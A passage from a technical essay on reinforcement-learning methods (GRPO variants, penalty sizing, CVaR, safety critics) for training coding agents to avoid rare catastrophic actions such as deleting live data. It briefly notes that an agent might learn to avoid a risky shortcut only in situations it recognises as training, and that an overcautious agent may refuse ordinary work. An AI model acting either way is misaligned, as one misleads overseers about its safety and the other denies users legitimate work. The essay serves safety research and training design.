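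It would also stop the penalty from discouraging the earlier actions that led the agent into danger. If the agent searched for the password on turn 35, that search is part of the cause, but a developer who marks only turn 41 as critical would not penalize it.

### Discarding groups with equal rewards

DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Peng and colleagues used, discards groups in which all the rewards are equal. According to Yu and colleagues, its dynamic sampling also draws other groups to replace them. This fills each training step with groups that can change the policy, but it also changes the mix of tasks.

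Suppose the developer draws 20% of tasks from the dangerous set, and the reward on these depends only on whether the data survive. With q at 1%, only 7.7% of the dangerous groups have unequal rewards. If 60% of ordinary groups have unequal rewards, the training software has to draw about 258 groups to fill a step with 128 that do. Only four of those 128 are dangerous, which is 3% of the step instead of the intended 20%. If q falls to 0.1%, the share drops to about 0.3%.

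The discarded groups would have had advantages of zero, so the agent loses no reward or penalty from them. In this example, each step has four informative dangerous groups instead of two, but it also needs twice as many rollouts. Many versions of GRPO also include a term that keeps the policy close to an earlier reference policy, and this term still acts on groups with equal rewards. But in those versions, discarding the dangerous tasks that the agent already handles safely removes that restraint on them.

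If the software keeps drawing those tasks, a safe agent that starts deleting data again will produce groups with mixed rewards, and these groups will return to training. But some methods, including GRESO, which Yu and colleagues mention, skip tasks that they predict will give equal rewards. Skipping dangerous tasks would remove both the training signal and the chance to notice that the agent has become worse, so a developer should exempt them.

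MT-GRPO, another method that Yu and colleagues mention, uses a sampler that preserves the intended mix of tasks. It was designed for training on several types of task that differ widely in how often all the rewards in a group are equal. In the running example, keeping dangerous tasks at 20% of the final batch would take about 2,650 rollouts per step on dangerous tasks alone at a q of 1%, and about 25,700 at a q of 0.1%. A developer would have to limit resampling and accept a smaller share of dangerous tasks once the agent rarely fails.

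Filtering also distorts the training log. Nearly all the remaining dangerous groups have exactly one deletion in eight rollouts, so the logged deletion rate is about 13% when q is 1% and 12.5% when q is 0.1%. An agent that had become ten times safer would look almost unchanged. The developer should therefore count deletions before the software discards any groups.

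## Set the size of the penalty

In most of the examples so far, a deletion costs one point of reward, the same as failing the task. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent gains by taking a risk. Suppose the agent can reset a database without checking which one it is connected to. This shortcut saves time, which earns a bonus of 0.1, but it destroys live data once in 1,000 uses. If L is the penalty for destroying the data, the shortcut stops paying when

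L / 1,000 > 0.1, or L > 100

The general break-even rule is

L > g / (r × s)

where g is the reward gained from the shortcut, r is the share of uses that destroy data, and s is the share of those accidents that the developer's check detects. If the check misses half of them, L has to exceed 200. A deliberate deletion needs a much smaller penalty because r is 1. If dropping the tables raises the chance of passing the tests from 60% to 95%, any penalty above 0.35 is enough, provided the check catches every deletion.

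Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty that is large enough whatever the task rewards are:

L = (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) × D / C

D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of avoiding harm. The first two factors together bound the total reward at stake. For the coding agent, that total is about 1, so with C at 0.001 the formula gives a penalty of about 1,000. The break-even rule gives 100 because the shortcut puts only 0.1 of reward at stake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes a similar comparison for actions that lead to harm within a fixed number of steps. The penalty has to be large enough that collecting the most reward possible before the harm is still worse than staying safe and collecting the least.

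Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 on an agent that had to cross a small grid without stepping into lava, with a quarter of its moves replaced by random ones. Penalties that were too small left the agent unsafe, and larger ones lengthened training. Too large a penalty also makes doing nothing the best policy. If even careful work earns 0.75 on average and destroys data once in 10,000 tasks, this happens when the penalty exceeds 7,500.

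### What a larger penalty costs

With a catastrophe rate of p and a penalty of L, the average penalty per rollout is pL and its variance is about pL². In the running example, p is 0.0001, so the variance is 0.0001 when L is 1, 1 when L is 100, and 100 when L is 1,000. If 75% of rollouts pass their tests, the variance of the task reward is only 0.19. At the break-even value of 100, the penalty therefore adds about five times as much variance as the task reward, even though a catastrophe occurs in only about one step in ten.

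A larger L can change which behaviour earns the most reward, but the relative error in the estimate of the penalty's effect stays at about 300% per step, so the developer still needs more deletions to estimate that effect accurately.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty

Suppose a group has G rollouts with equal task rewards, and one of them destroys data. The penalty lowers the group's mean by L/G. The harmful rollout is then L(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others is L/G above it. The standard deviation is L√(G − 1)/G. Dividing by it gives

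advantage of the harmful rollout = −√(G − 1)

advantage of each other rollout = 1/√(G − 1)

For a group of eight, these are −2.65 and 0.38. L cancels out, so a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as a penalty of 1,000. Some software calculates the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which changes the figures to −2.47 and 0.35, but L still cancels.

If the other rollouts differ in task reward, L does have an effect, but it is mostly unwanted. The table shows a group in which five rollouts pass the tests safely, two fail, and one passes by deleting the data.

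| L | Advantage for passing safely | Advantage for failing | Advantage for deleting | Gap between passing and failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.15 | −2.62 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.387 | 0.356 | −2.65 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.379 | 0.376 | −2.65 | 0.003 |

Raising L from 2 to 1,000 strengthens the push against deletion by only a quarter, but it almost erases the difference in advantage between success and failure. Once L is above 6, failed rollouts get a positive advantage, so training reinforces them. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn written music into programs, describes the general problem that when software adds several rewards together before normalizing them, the one with the most variance can dominate the advantage.

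This affects few groups in the running example, but it affects about 21 of the 128 groups in each step once the developer has raised q and the share of dangerous tasks to 20% each. The agent most needs to learn how to repair a migration safely from these groups, but it can no longer learn from them to tell a good repair from a failed one.

The break-even rule also fails under GRPO. Suppose four of the eight rollouts in every group take the shortcut, and all eight pass the tests. In a group without an accident, the reward is 1.1 with the shortcut and 1 without it, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. A thousand uses of the shortcut fill 250 groups, and in the 249 without an accident, every use gets +1. In the group with the accident, the harmful rollout gets about −2.65, but the other three shortcuts still get about +0.38 each. The shortcut's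 total is more than +990 however large L is, so training makes it more common. With these numbers, training with GRPO makes the shortcut less common only if it destroys data in at least about a quarter of its uses. More variation in the task rewards would lower that threshold, because the bonus would then produce smaller advantages.

### Rare failures as accuracy rises

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, studied what happens to these advantages over a training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and measured its advantages at several checkpoints. As accuracy rose, most advantages shrank towards zero, while the remaining failures became rarer and carried larger negative advantages. If c is the share of correct rollouts in a group, the two values are

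correct: √((1 − c) / c)

incorrect: −√(c / (1 − c))

A failure gets a penalty of −1 when half of its group is correct and −2.65 when seven of eight are. Larger groups allow larger penalties, up to −7.9 for a single failure among 64. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting corrections sparse and potentially unstable.

In the running example, the deletion's advantage can barely grow, because nearly all informative groups already contain just one deletion. The growth matters more when the developer starts from restored or prefilled states where the agent deletes the data half the time.

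Zhou and colleagues also explain why a large negative advantage may have less effect than its size suggests. Once GRPO's clipping rule switches off the penalty for a token, the term that keeps the policy close to a reference model pulls that token's probability back up. If the reference model deletes data in 1% of dangerous situations, this term pulls the agent towards that rate.

Their own method reweights each task by the model's confidence and by 1 − 4(d − ½)², where d is the share of failed rollouts. This favours tasks that the model solves about half the time. If one rollout in eight makes a deletion, the weight is at most 0.44, which would more than halve the correction for that rare deletion.

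### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a change called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight rollouts with one deletion and otherwise equal rewards, the rollout with the deletion gets −0.875L and the others get 0.125L each. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that subtracting the group's mean is the same as comparing each rollout with the average of the others, apart from a constant factor.

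L now has its intended effect. In the shortcut example, the bonus adds 50 to the shortcut's total over the 250 groups, and the accident subtracts L/2. These cancel when L is 100, which matches the break-even rule.

Dr. GRPO also removes standard GRPO's division of each rollout's update by its length. With that division, a deletion in a 2,000-token rollout gets only a tenth of the penalty per token that it would get in a 200-token rollout, so an agent that deletes data after many failed attempts would get a weaker correction at the moment of deletion. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' mathematics experiments, Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter.

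The evidence on dividing by the standard deviation is mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which trained models on a number puzzle, found that it generally lowered final performance. But in *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format, and found that removing the division hurt formatting. Standard GRPO, which includes the division, raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 5% to 76%. Without it, the share fell to zero, although accuracy was almost the same. The format reward may have had too little influence because it ranged only from 0 to 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

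A small deletion penalty could be lost in the same way. With L at 1, removing the division weakens the deletion's advantage from −2.65 to −0.875, so the developer would need an L of about 3 to keep it as strong. A very large L has the opposite problem. With L at 100, one deletion gets an advantage of −87.5, while the gap between passing and failing is only 1. Training software often caps the total size of an update, which prevents a huge jump but also shrinks everything else the agent would have learned in that step.

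### Normalizing task reward and harm separately

GDPO, the method that Liu, Dong and colleagues propose, keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately:

advantage = normalized task reward − w × normalized harm

The developer chooses the weight w. In the group with five safe passes, two failures and one deletion, when w is 1, a safe pass gets 0.96, a failure gets −1.35 and the deletion gets −2.07. Raising w to 3 lowers the deletion's value to −7.36, but the gap between a safe pass and a failure stays at 2.31 for any w.

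The method then divides all advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch. When the weight w is large, this rescaling brings back part of the original problem. If every group has some variation in task reward, one deletion among 128 groups shrinks the batch's task advantages by about a quarter when w is 10. The shortcut example needs a w of about 660 instead of 100 because normalization has changed the units. At that weight, the task advantages shrink by a factor of 58.

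In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO reached 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO, averaged over five runs. Both rewards were for common behaviour, so the experiment does not show how well GDPO handles a rare harm.

Another experiment suggests that developers can't choose w by intuition. A model received separate rewards for correct mathematics and for short answers, and it first learned to write short answers, which was easier. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. Similarly, the coding agent would be rewarded for passing the tests only if the data survives. This removes the gain from a deliberate deletion, but a risky shortcut still earns its bonus in the other 999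 uses.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adjust the weight automatically in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The developer sets a target for the rate of harm, and the weight rises while the measured rate is above the target and falls while it is below. They show that this works badly if the software adds the rewards before normalizing them, because changing one weight then alters the influence of every other reward. When they normalized each reward separately, their agents kept closer to the targets in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

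The grid world had a target of 1% for stepping on lava, which is high enough to measure in one batch. With a target of 1 in 100,000, most batches of 1,024 rollouts would contain no deletion, so the penalty weight would drift down in most steps and jump after a deletion. If the agent never deleted anything in training, the penalty would gradually fall to zero. The developer can avoid this by setting the target for q on a large set of dangerous tasks and giving the weight a minimum value.

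### Scaling and clipping large rewards

Rewards of very different sizes were a problem before GRPO. An early system for playing Atari games clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but the system counted it as 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping makes an agent maximize how often it gets rewards instead of their total. Clipping can also make a deletion penalty too small to satisfy the break-even rule. If the largest allowed penalty is 5, it outweighs a bonus of 0.1 only if the shortcut destroys data in more than 2% of its uses.

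Their alternative, PopArt, helps methods such as PPO that train a network to predict future reward. It rescales the network's targets by a running average and standard deviation. Whenever the scale changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the existing predictions stay the same. A normalized target can't exceed

√((1 − β) / β)

in size, where β is the weight given to the newest observation in the running average. With β at 0.0001, the limit is about 100. Setting β to 1/8 gives √7, the same limit that GRPO imposes on one deletion in a group of eight. A longer memory therefore preserves more of a rare penalty's size. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used a β of 0.0003 for agents that learned many tasks at once, which gives a limit of about 58.

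*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested PopArt on Catch, a simple game. When all rewards were 1,000 times their usual size, an agent scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. At the usual size, the scores were 0.993 without it and 0.975 with it. This shows that large rewards can prevent learning and that PopArt's rescaling can fix the problem. But the test enlarged every reward equally, so it doesn't show whether an agent using PopArt would still learn from ordinary task rewards alongside one rare, enormous penalty.

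A developer can keep task reward and harm separate by training one network to predict the reward and another to predict the probability of harm. van Hasselt and colleagues note that normalizing each part of a prediction separately distinguishes its natural size from its importance. The harm network only has to predict a number between 0 and 1, which the developer then multiplies by L. The developer can also use this network's predictions to penalize steps that come before the catastrophe. The network still needs examples of harm to learn from.

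### Choosing a value

The developer can start by estimating g and r for the shortcuts the agent takes in training. Because the estimate of r will usually rest on a few accidents, using the low end of its plausible range is safer. For example, three accidents in 3,000 uses are consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 5,000, and at that rate the break-even penalty would be about 500 instead of 100.

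If the required L is above about 10, I would make accidents more common in training before using a penalty that large. If the shortcut destroys data in one of every five training uses, L only has to exceed 0.5, provided the software doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The agent must not be able to recognize these riskier situations before it takes the shortcut, or it may learn to avoid the shortcut only in them.

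Before training, the developer should run a few invented groups through the software and print the advantages. A deletion should rank below an honest failure, and a safe pass should rank clearly above both. The developer can then do short runs with, for example, half, double and five times the break-even penalty to see how each value affects q and ordinary task success. The best choice is the smallest penalty that lowers q on new dangerous tasks without harming performance on the matched harmless ones.

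| Sign of a wrong choice | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Updates jump in steps with a deletion, and results get worse afterwards | L is too large for updates without normalization | Lower L and make deletions more common in training |
| The agent completes fewer ordinary tasks or refuses to drop scratch databases | The penalty outweighs the task reward, or a shared division has erased the task signal | Compare the advantages of passing and failing rollouts in groups with a deletion |
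| q does not change | L is below break-even, normalization or clipping cancels it, or the run has too few informative groups | Count the informative groups, then print the deletion's advantage at two values of L |

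## Optimise for the worst outcomes instead of the average

Even with a larger penalty, training maximises an average. A developer can instead change the objective to measure only the worst outcomes. Finance has long used such measures, and researchers have adapted them to reinforcement learning.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Let R be the total reward of a rollout, or its return, and let α be a small share, such as 1%. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the worst share α of outcomes:

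VaR = the smallest v for which P(R ≤ v) ≥ α

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks, it approaches the worst possible return.

Suppose a safe rollout returns 1, and one rollout in 10,000 destroys data and returns −1,000. The average return is 0.90. Within the worst 1% of outcomes, one in a hundred is a catastrophe and the rest return 1, so

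CVaR at 1% = 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 1 ≈ −9.0

VaR at 1% is 1, because far fewer than 1% of rollouts return less than 1. It would still be 1 if the penalty for destroying the data were a million points, so VaR alone is no use here.

Papers often define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR. This works if returns vary continuously, but in the example every return is at or below 1, so the definition would give 0.90. Rockafellar and Uryasev's variational form, which Liu, Wu and colleagues use in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), avoids the problem:

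CVaR = max over η of [ η − (1/α) × E[(η − R)₊] ]

Here (η − R)₊ is the amount by which a return falls short of η, or zero if it doesn't. VaR is a value of η that maximises the expression. In the example, setting η to 1 gives 1 − 100 × 0.0001 × 1,001, or about −9.0. Setting it to 0 gives −10, and setting it to 2 gives about −108. Training software can treat η as one more number to learn.

CVaR at 1% can still fail to distinguish a rare disaster from a more common mishap. An agent that returns −9 in one rollout in 100 and 1 in all others also has an average of 0.90 and a CVaR at 1% of −9. The two agents' CVaRs differ clearly only when α is close to the catastrophe rate. At an α of 0.01%, CVaR is −9 for the agent with the more common mishap and −1,000 for the one that destroys data.

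### The batch may contain no catastrophe

Each training step has to estimate CVaR from its own rollouts. In the running example, the worst 1% of a step's 1,024 rollouts is about ten rollouts, and these include a catastrophe in only about one step in ten. In the other steps, all ten return 1, so the estimated CVaR is 1. When a catastrophe occurs, the estimate is about −99.

These estimates average out to roughly the right value over many steps, but CVaR gives the developer no more examples of deletion, because it only gives more weight to catastrophes that the agent has already sampled. Lowering α doesn't help, because the worst 0.01% of 1,024 rollouts is about a tenth of one rollout.

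### The CVaR gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a way to train a policy on this objective. One update works as follows:

1. Run N rollouts and sort them by return.
2. Take the return at position αN, rounded up, as the estimate v of VaR.
3. Keep only the rollouts that return v or less.
4. Give each of these an advantage of R − v, and divide the sum of their updates by αN.

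As a formula,

gradient of CVaR ≈ 1/(αN) × sum over rollouts with R_i ≤ v of (R_i − v) ∇ log π(rollout i)

The baseline here has to be VaR, whereas ordinary policy-gradient training allows any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. When the policy changes, the probabilities of returns inside the tail change and the tail's edge moves. Since the tail always holds a share α of outcomes, any probability it gains at the edge must equal what it loses inside. Accounting for this turns R into R − v. Tamar and colleagues show that without this baseline, training on the worst rollouts can produce a gradient that is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited data. With it, the estimate is still slightly biased because v comes from a sample, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

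No rollout in the tail returns more than v, so every advantage is negative or zero. The update makes bad behaviour less likely but never directly makes good behaviour more likely.

If one rollout in the example's batch destroys data and the others all return 1, then v is 1 and only the catastrophe affects the update. Its coefficient is −1,001/10.24, or about −98. Training on the average return would give a coefficient of about −0.98, so CVaR strengthens the correction by a factor of 1/α, here 100. The relative error stays at about 300% per step, as it does with a larger penalty.

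Ordinary variation in returns causes more noise when training on the worst outcomes than when training on the average. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and at an α of 1% only about ten of the 1,024 rollouts count. If rollouts inside and outside the tail vary by similar amounts, the variance is about 100 times as high as with the whole batch.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. Both the CVaR method and the ordinary one started from a policy that had already had some ordinary training. With α at 5% and 1,000 games per update, the CVaR method reached a higher CVaR but a lower average score. Its policy avoided deep wells, which are narrow gaps that can earn many points when a piece fills them but let the stack grow taller until then. In another test, α was 1% and each update used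 only 200 games, so just two games counted. Importance sampling made learning more than twice as fast in that test.

The best policy for CVaR may also have to depend on the reward so far, because a rollout's total reward determines whether it is in the tail. A language-model agent can usually read its own history, but it can't necessarily see its reward so far.

### When tail training overlooks success

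Discarding most of the batch can stop learning. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this problem blindness to success. It occurs when a policy has a tail barrier, meaning that all returns in the worst share β of outcomes are equal. If β is larger than α, every rollout that the method keeps has a return equal to v, so all the advantages are zero.

Suppose a quarter of the coding agent's rollouts fail their tests and return 0. In a step without a catastrophe, the worst 1% are all failures, so v is 0 and the policy doesn't change. The method discards the 75% of rollouts that passed, which the agent could have learned from.

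Random variation between batches is unlikely to end the deadlock. Greenberg and colleagues prove that

P(escape within n steps) ≤ n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α at 5%, β at 25% and 400 rollouts per step, the chance of escape within a million steps is less than one in ten million.

Tamar and colleagues assumed continuous returns in their proofs. They suggested adding a tiny amount of noise to discrete returns and saw no problem in Tetris, where scores are whole numbers. Noise would not help the coding agent, because it breaks ties between failed rollouts without any information about which came closer to success. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also warns that assuming continuous rewards hides the vanishing gradient.

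A barrier can also arise when a developer has made deletions common. If 20% of tasks are dangerous and the agent deletes the data in 20% of those rollouts, a step contains about 41 deletions. With α at 1%, the worst ten rollouts are all deletions that return −1,000. Because these returns are equal, the update is zero, even though the batch contains many useful examples. Unless the developer uses importance weights when calculating v, α has to be larger than the share of deletions in the batch.

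Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate blindness to success in a maze with a short route and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one, up to 32 steps. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route deducts a random amount that averages 32 points. The short route has the best average return and the long one the best CVaR. Early in training, about 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, so their returns were equally low. The standard CVaR method, with α at 5%, never learned from the episodes that reached the target by the long route.

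The proposed solution, CeSoR, has two parts. The first, soft risk, starts with α at 100% and gradually lowers it to the target, so the agent learns to succeed before it concentrates on its worst results. The second is a sampler that controls the conditions of each episode, such as how often the guard appears. It uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly finds the conditions that gave the worst returns and samples similar ones more often. Some episodes still come from the original distribution, and importance weights correct for the changed sampling in the rest.

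The sampler reduces the noise in the gradient. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing episodes directly from the tail would reduce the gradient's variance to at most α times its original value, which makes up for using only a fraction α of the data. A real sampler can only approximate this, because it controls the conditions of each episode but not the agent's actions.

In three simulated tasks, CeSoR learned faster than the standard CVaR method and reached a higher CVaR and a higher average return. It learned to take the long route in the maze. In the driving task, an agent trained on average return had an accident and the standard CVaR agent stayed unnecessarily far behind the car in front, while CeSoR kept a safe but shorter distance. In the third task, CeSoR handled a rare peak in user requests while paying for fewer servers than the standard CVaR agent did.

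A similar sampler for the coding agent could vary the error messages, the permissions and whether a backup exists. It would find dangerous states more often, but the agent would still have to choose to delete the data.

### Tail training for language models

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) applies soft risk to models that complete text. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises the average score from a reward model. The paper's version, RA-RLHF, first fine-tunes the model on positive or non-toxic text, then trains it on whole batches of 128 responses for 30 iterations. After that, it trains on only the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. Their share of the batch shrinks steadily until 95% of the way through training, ending at 40% for movie reviews and 20% for Wikipedia comments.

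In the first of three tasks, the model had to continue a movie review in a positive tone. In the others, it had to continue comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, or passages from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, without being toxic. The main experiments used GPT-2 (117 million parameters), and one used GPT-J (6 billion). The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better, and the review and toxicity tasks use different scales.

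| Task and model | Before training | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the toxicity tasks are much larger than the differences between random seeds. The GPT-2 result on reviews is less certain, because its standard deviation over three seeds was 0.51. RA-RLHF also raised the average over all prompts, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on reviews and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, though each comparison used one seed. RA-RLHF slightly worsened perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. On reviews, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

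The higher averages differ from the result in Tetris, where the CVaR policy had a lower average score. One possible reason is that ordinary RLHF had left the most room for improvement on difficult prompts. Another is that RA-RLHF trains on the lowest-scoring responses with ordinary PPO, whose baseline is a predicted reward instead of VaR, so it doesn't follow the exact CVaR gradient.

The "tail" in these results consists of difficult prompts. The scores measure how well a model responds to a hostile prompt on average, but not how bad its worst response is.

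Liu, Wu and colleagues measured the worst responses by sampling 64 responses to each test prompt and averaging the scores of the lowest. Their method trains a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose the level of caution without retraining. A small network predicts a score threshold η for each prompt. Training raises η if fewer than a share α of the responses score below it and lowers η if more do. A response that scores above η gets a reward of η, and one that scores below it gets η minus 1/α times the shortfall.

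They trained the model with α at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it at levels in between. The tasks were positive movie reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and a set of requests covering 19 categories of harm. The main results are for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Further tests used models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. The first two rows below show RA-RLHF models with a fixed α.

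| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α fixed at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| α fixed at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on the worst 10% improved the harmlessness of the worst responses much more than training on the worst 90%, without reducing harmlessness over the broader range. On reviews, it may have lowered quality over the worst 80%, but the scores varied by about 0.25 between seeds. For toxicity, the score on the worst 20% was −0.105 after training on the worst 10% and −0.292 after training on the worst 90%. The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each level. Telling an untrained model to be cautious at a given level worked poorly. It scored only 0.98 for harmlessness on the worst 20%.

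These scores come from the same automatic models that supplied the training rewards. A separate judge model, Gemma 4, also rated the adjustable model about equal to the specialised ones, although the specialised model won 56% of comparisons in the strictest harmlessness test. Liu, Wu and colleagues did not use human judges, and they acknowledge that there is no standard way to choose α.

Neither study trained an agent to use tools or dealt with very rare harm. The smallest tail either used was 10% of outcomes, a thousand times the 0.01% catastrophe rate in the running example. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove bounds on the error of their gradient estimates that grow roughly as 1/α² when the tail fraction α is small. Shrinking the tail from 10% to 0.01% would make the bound about a million times larger for the same number of samples. Toxic text is also easier to obtain than catastrophic actions,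 because a model often continues a toxic prompt with more toxic text.

### Adversaries and exponential utility

A stricter objective considers only the worst conditions:

maximise over policies: min over conditions c of E[R | c]

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained an adversary to make conditions harder for the agent. The attacker that writes dangerous tasks for a coding agent has a similar role. EPOpt, a method by Rajeswaran and colleagues, runs the policy in varied simulated environments and trains on the worst-performing fraction of the rollouts, without a learned adversary.

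Optimising CVaR is equivalent to training against an adversary that can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. With α at 1%, this adversary can raise the example's catastrophe rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which lowers the average return to −9.0. But it can't produce outcomes that had zero probability. An adversary that designs new conditions can create dangerous states that never occur in ordinary training. However, if it chooses conditions in which no policy can succeed, the minimum return depends only on those conditions, so improving the agent elsewhere doesn't change the objective.

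Exponential utility keeps every rollout but gives the bad ones more weight:

U = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λR)]

U is close to the average return when λ is close to zero, and approaches the worst possible return as λ grows. The table compares two agents that earn 1 in all their other rollouts.

| Objective | Returns −1,000 in 1 of 10,000 rollouts | Returns −9 in 1 of 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 |
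| CVaR at 1% | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| CVaR at 0.01% | −1,000 | −9.0 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.01 | −116 | 0.89 |
| Worst outcome | −1,000 | −9.0 |

Unlike CVaR at 1%, exponential utility clearly separates the two agents. But with λ at 0.01, a rollout that returns −1,000 has about 22,000 times the weight of one that returns 1, so a single catastrophe dominates the batch. If the batch has no catastrophe and every rollout returns 1, exponential utility, CVaR and the average all give an estimate of 1.

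### Bad luck and bad choices

A rollout can end badly because of chance in the environment or because the agent happened to sample a bad action. Changing the objective affects these two causes differently.

Take the shortcut that earns a bonus of 0.1 but destroys live data once in 1,000 uses. After the agent has chosen it, chance decides the outcome. Suppose every rollout passes its tests for a reward of 1 and the penalty for destroying data is 50. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages 1.05, so it does better than a careful agent, which gets 1. But a tenth of its worst 1% of outcomes are accidents, which puts its CVaR at

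1.1 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.9

The careful agent's CVaR is 1. Switching from the average to CVaR at 1% therefore changes which behaviour is best and lowers the break-even penalty from 100 to 1.

In the running example, the agent itself decides whether to delete the data. If it could finish the task just as well without deleting anything, then never deleting already gives the best average return, and it gives the best CVaR too.

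Which rollouts are compared also matters. RA-RLHF selects the worst responses across a batch of different prompts, so many may be selected because the prompt was hostile. Liu, Wu and colleagues compare 32 responses to the same prompt, which isolates the effect of the model's choices. A GRPO group of eight would isolate it too, but is too small for an α of 1%. If the tail contains only one rollout, that rollout's return equals v, so its advantage is zero. The tail therefore needs at least two rollouts, which is 25% of a group of eight.

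### CVaR or a larger penalty

The case for CVaR is strongest when an agent can cause many kinds of harm. A coding agent might delete a log, email a file to the wrong customer or destroy a database. A developer who optimises the average has to set a high enough penalty for each one. CVaR gives the currently worst outcomes 1/α times their usual weight, and as training removes them, the next worst take their place. The developer still has to score each harm, but setting a score somewhat too low is less likely to make a dangerous shortcut worthwhile.

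For a single harm of fixed size, a larger penalty can do exactly the same thing. If every safe rollout returns 1, every catastrophe returns −L, and the catastrophe rate p is below α, then

CVaR = 1 − (p/α) × (L + 1)

If the return for a catastrophe is set to −L′, the average return is 1 − p × (L′ + 1). This equals the CVaR when L′ + 1 = (L + 1)/α, so if L is 1,000 and α is 1%, L′ is about 100,000. Both objectives then rank policies in the same order and have the same gradient, so CVaR is only another way to set the penalty.

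The average and the CVaR differ when safe rollouts also vary, and here the average has the advantage of rewarding a higher pass rate. Suppose a quarter of the coding agent's rollouts fail and return 0. The worst 1% of outcomes then contains one catastrophe for every 99 failures, which gives a CVaR of −10. Raising the pass rate from 75% to 95% leaves the CVaR at −10, because successful rollouts are outside the tail in both cases. An agent that does no work would score higher, with a CVaR of 0.

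The developer can avoid this by maximising the average subject to a minimum CVaR, which Tamar and colleagues mention as an option, or by maximising a mixture of the average and CVaR. In this example, putting 5% of the weight on CVaR is equivalent to maximising the average with a penalty about six times as large, and working is still better than doing nothing. With 10% of the weight on CVaR, the equivalent penalty is about 12,000, and doing nothing is again the best policy.

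## Train a model of danger that gives earlier warnings

A larger penalty or a tail objective acts only on rollouts in which the agent has already destroyed something. A developer can also train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate at every step the probability of a catastrophe later in the rollout, and then penalize the steps that raise that probability. The safety critic changes what the agent learns, unlike the failure predictors that Uesato and colleagues used to choose which tests to run.

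### How risk spreads to earlier steps

A safety critic estimates the risk of taking action a in state s, which has a recursive definition:

risk(s, a) = 1, if a catastrophe follows at once

risk(s, a) = γ × E[risk(s′, a′)], otherwise

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the rollout ends safely, the remaining risk is 0. If γ is 0.9 and a catastrophe is certain to happen five steps after the current one, the risk is 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

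| Further steps until a certain catastrophe | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
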